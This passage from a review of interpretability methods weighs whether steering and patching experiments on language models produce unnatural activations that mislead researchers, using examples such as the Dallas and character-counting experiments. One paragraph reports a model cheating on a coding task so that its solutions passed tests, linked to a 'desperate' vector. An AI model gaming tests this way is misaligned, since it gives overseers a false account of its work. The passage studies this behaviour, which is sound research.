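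Counting characters gave a similar result. When the model only had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, no count appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not affect where it broke the line. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The counting curve that Gurnee and colleagues found may therefore guide line breaks without giving the model a number it can reason about. Anthropic invited commentaries from Dehaene, Naccache and others, and Neel Nanda's includes an independent replication of some of the paper's findings on an open-weight model.

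### Activations that never occur naturally

All these experiments alter activations, and an altered activation may be unlike any that the model produces without intervention. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed in theory and in experiments that common interventions often produce such activations. Some of these changes are harmless because later layers ignore them. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that others are "pernicious" because they produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

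A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose that a later layer calculates the score for "Austin" from an activation (a, b) as

score = a + ReLU(b − 5)

and that b stays between 0 and 2 in ordinary text. The second term is then always zero, so b has no influence on the answer. If an experimenter raises b from 1 to 9, the score rises by 4. The experimenter would conclude that the model uses b to answer "Austin", although it never does.

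The objection applies most clearly to strong steering. In the Dallas experiment, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their usual values, which the features never take in normal operation. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the strength of steering with the length of a whole activation, but we cannot tell from this how strongly "desperate" is naturally present. They do have some evidence from an unaltered run of one coding task, where the "desperate" vector became more active as the model's solutions failed and less active once a cheat had passed the tests. That fits the steering results, but it cannot establish that the vector caused the cheating.

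Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping activations closer to their natural values. Hoang and colleagues set features to zero, as do Liu and Deng, and zero is the value those features have on most text. Steering along manifolds keeps activations near shapes that occur naturally, and concept patching copies whole activations from real runs. The basic swap in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* exchanges two strengths already present in the activation. But doubling the change raised the number of successes from 76 to 101, so some results depended on a larger change than the basic swap.

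The most persuasive reply comes from the experiment that split each representation in two. Swapping the remainder changed the answer 28 percent of the time. When the researchers repeated the swap while holding the relevant word directions at their values from the unaltered run, the rate fell to 6 percent. Most of the remainder's effect therefore passed through the word directions. An unrelated hidden pathway would not need those directions, so holding them fixed would not have weakened its effect.

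An intervention can give each part of an activation a natural value and still produce an unnatural combination. After a swap from "spider" to "ant", for example, most of the activation may still represent a spider, and that combination might never occur in ordinary text. Grant and colleagues propose training interventions so that they keep activations closer to the model's usual ones. But distance from the usual activations is not enough to identify the harmful cases, because a large change may be harmless if later layers ignore it.

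In the Dallas experiment, researchers could compare the model's later activations after the swap from Texas to California with those in the Oakland prompt, which leads to "Sacramento" without any intervention. If the same features led to the answer with similar strengths in both, the result would be much harder to attribute to a mechanism that the model never uses.
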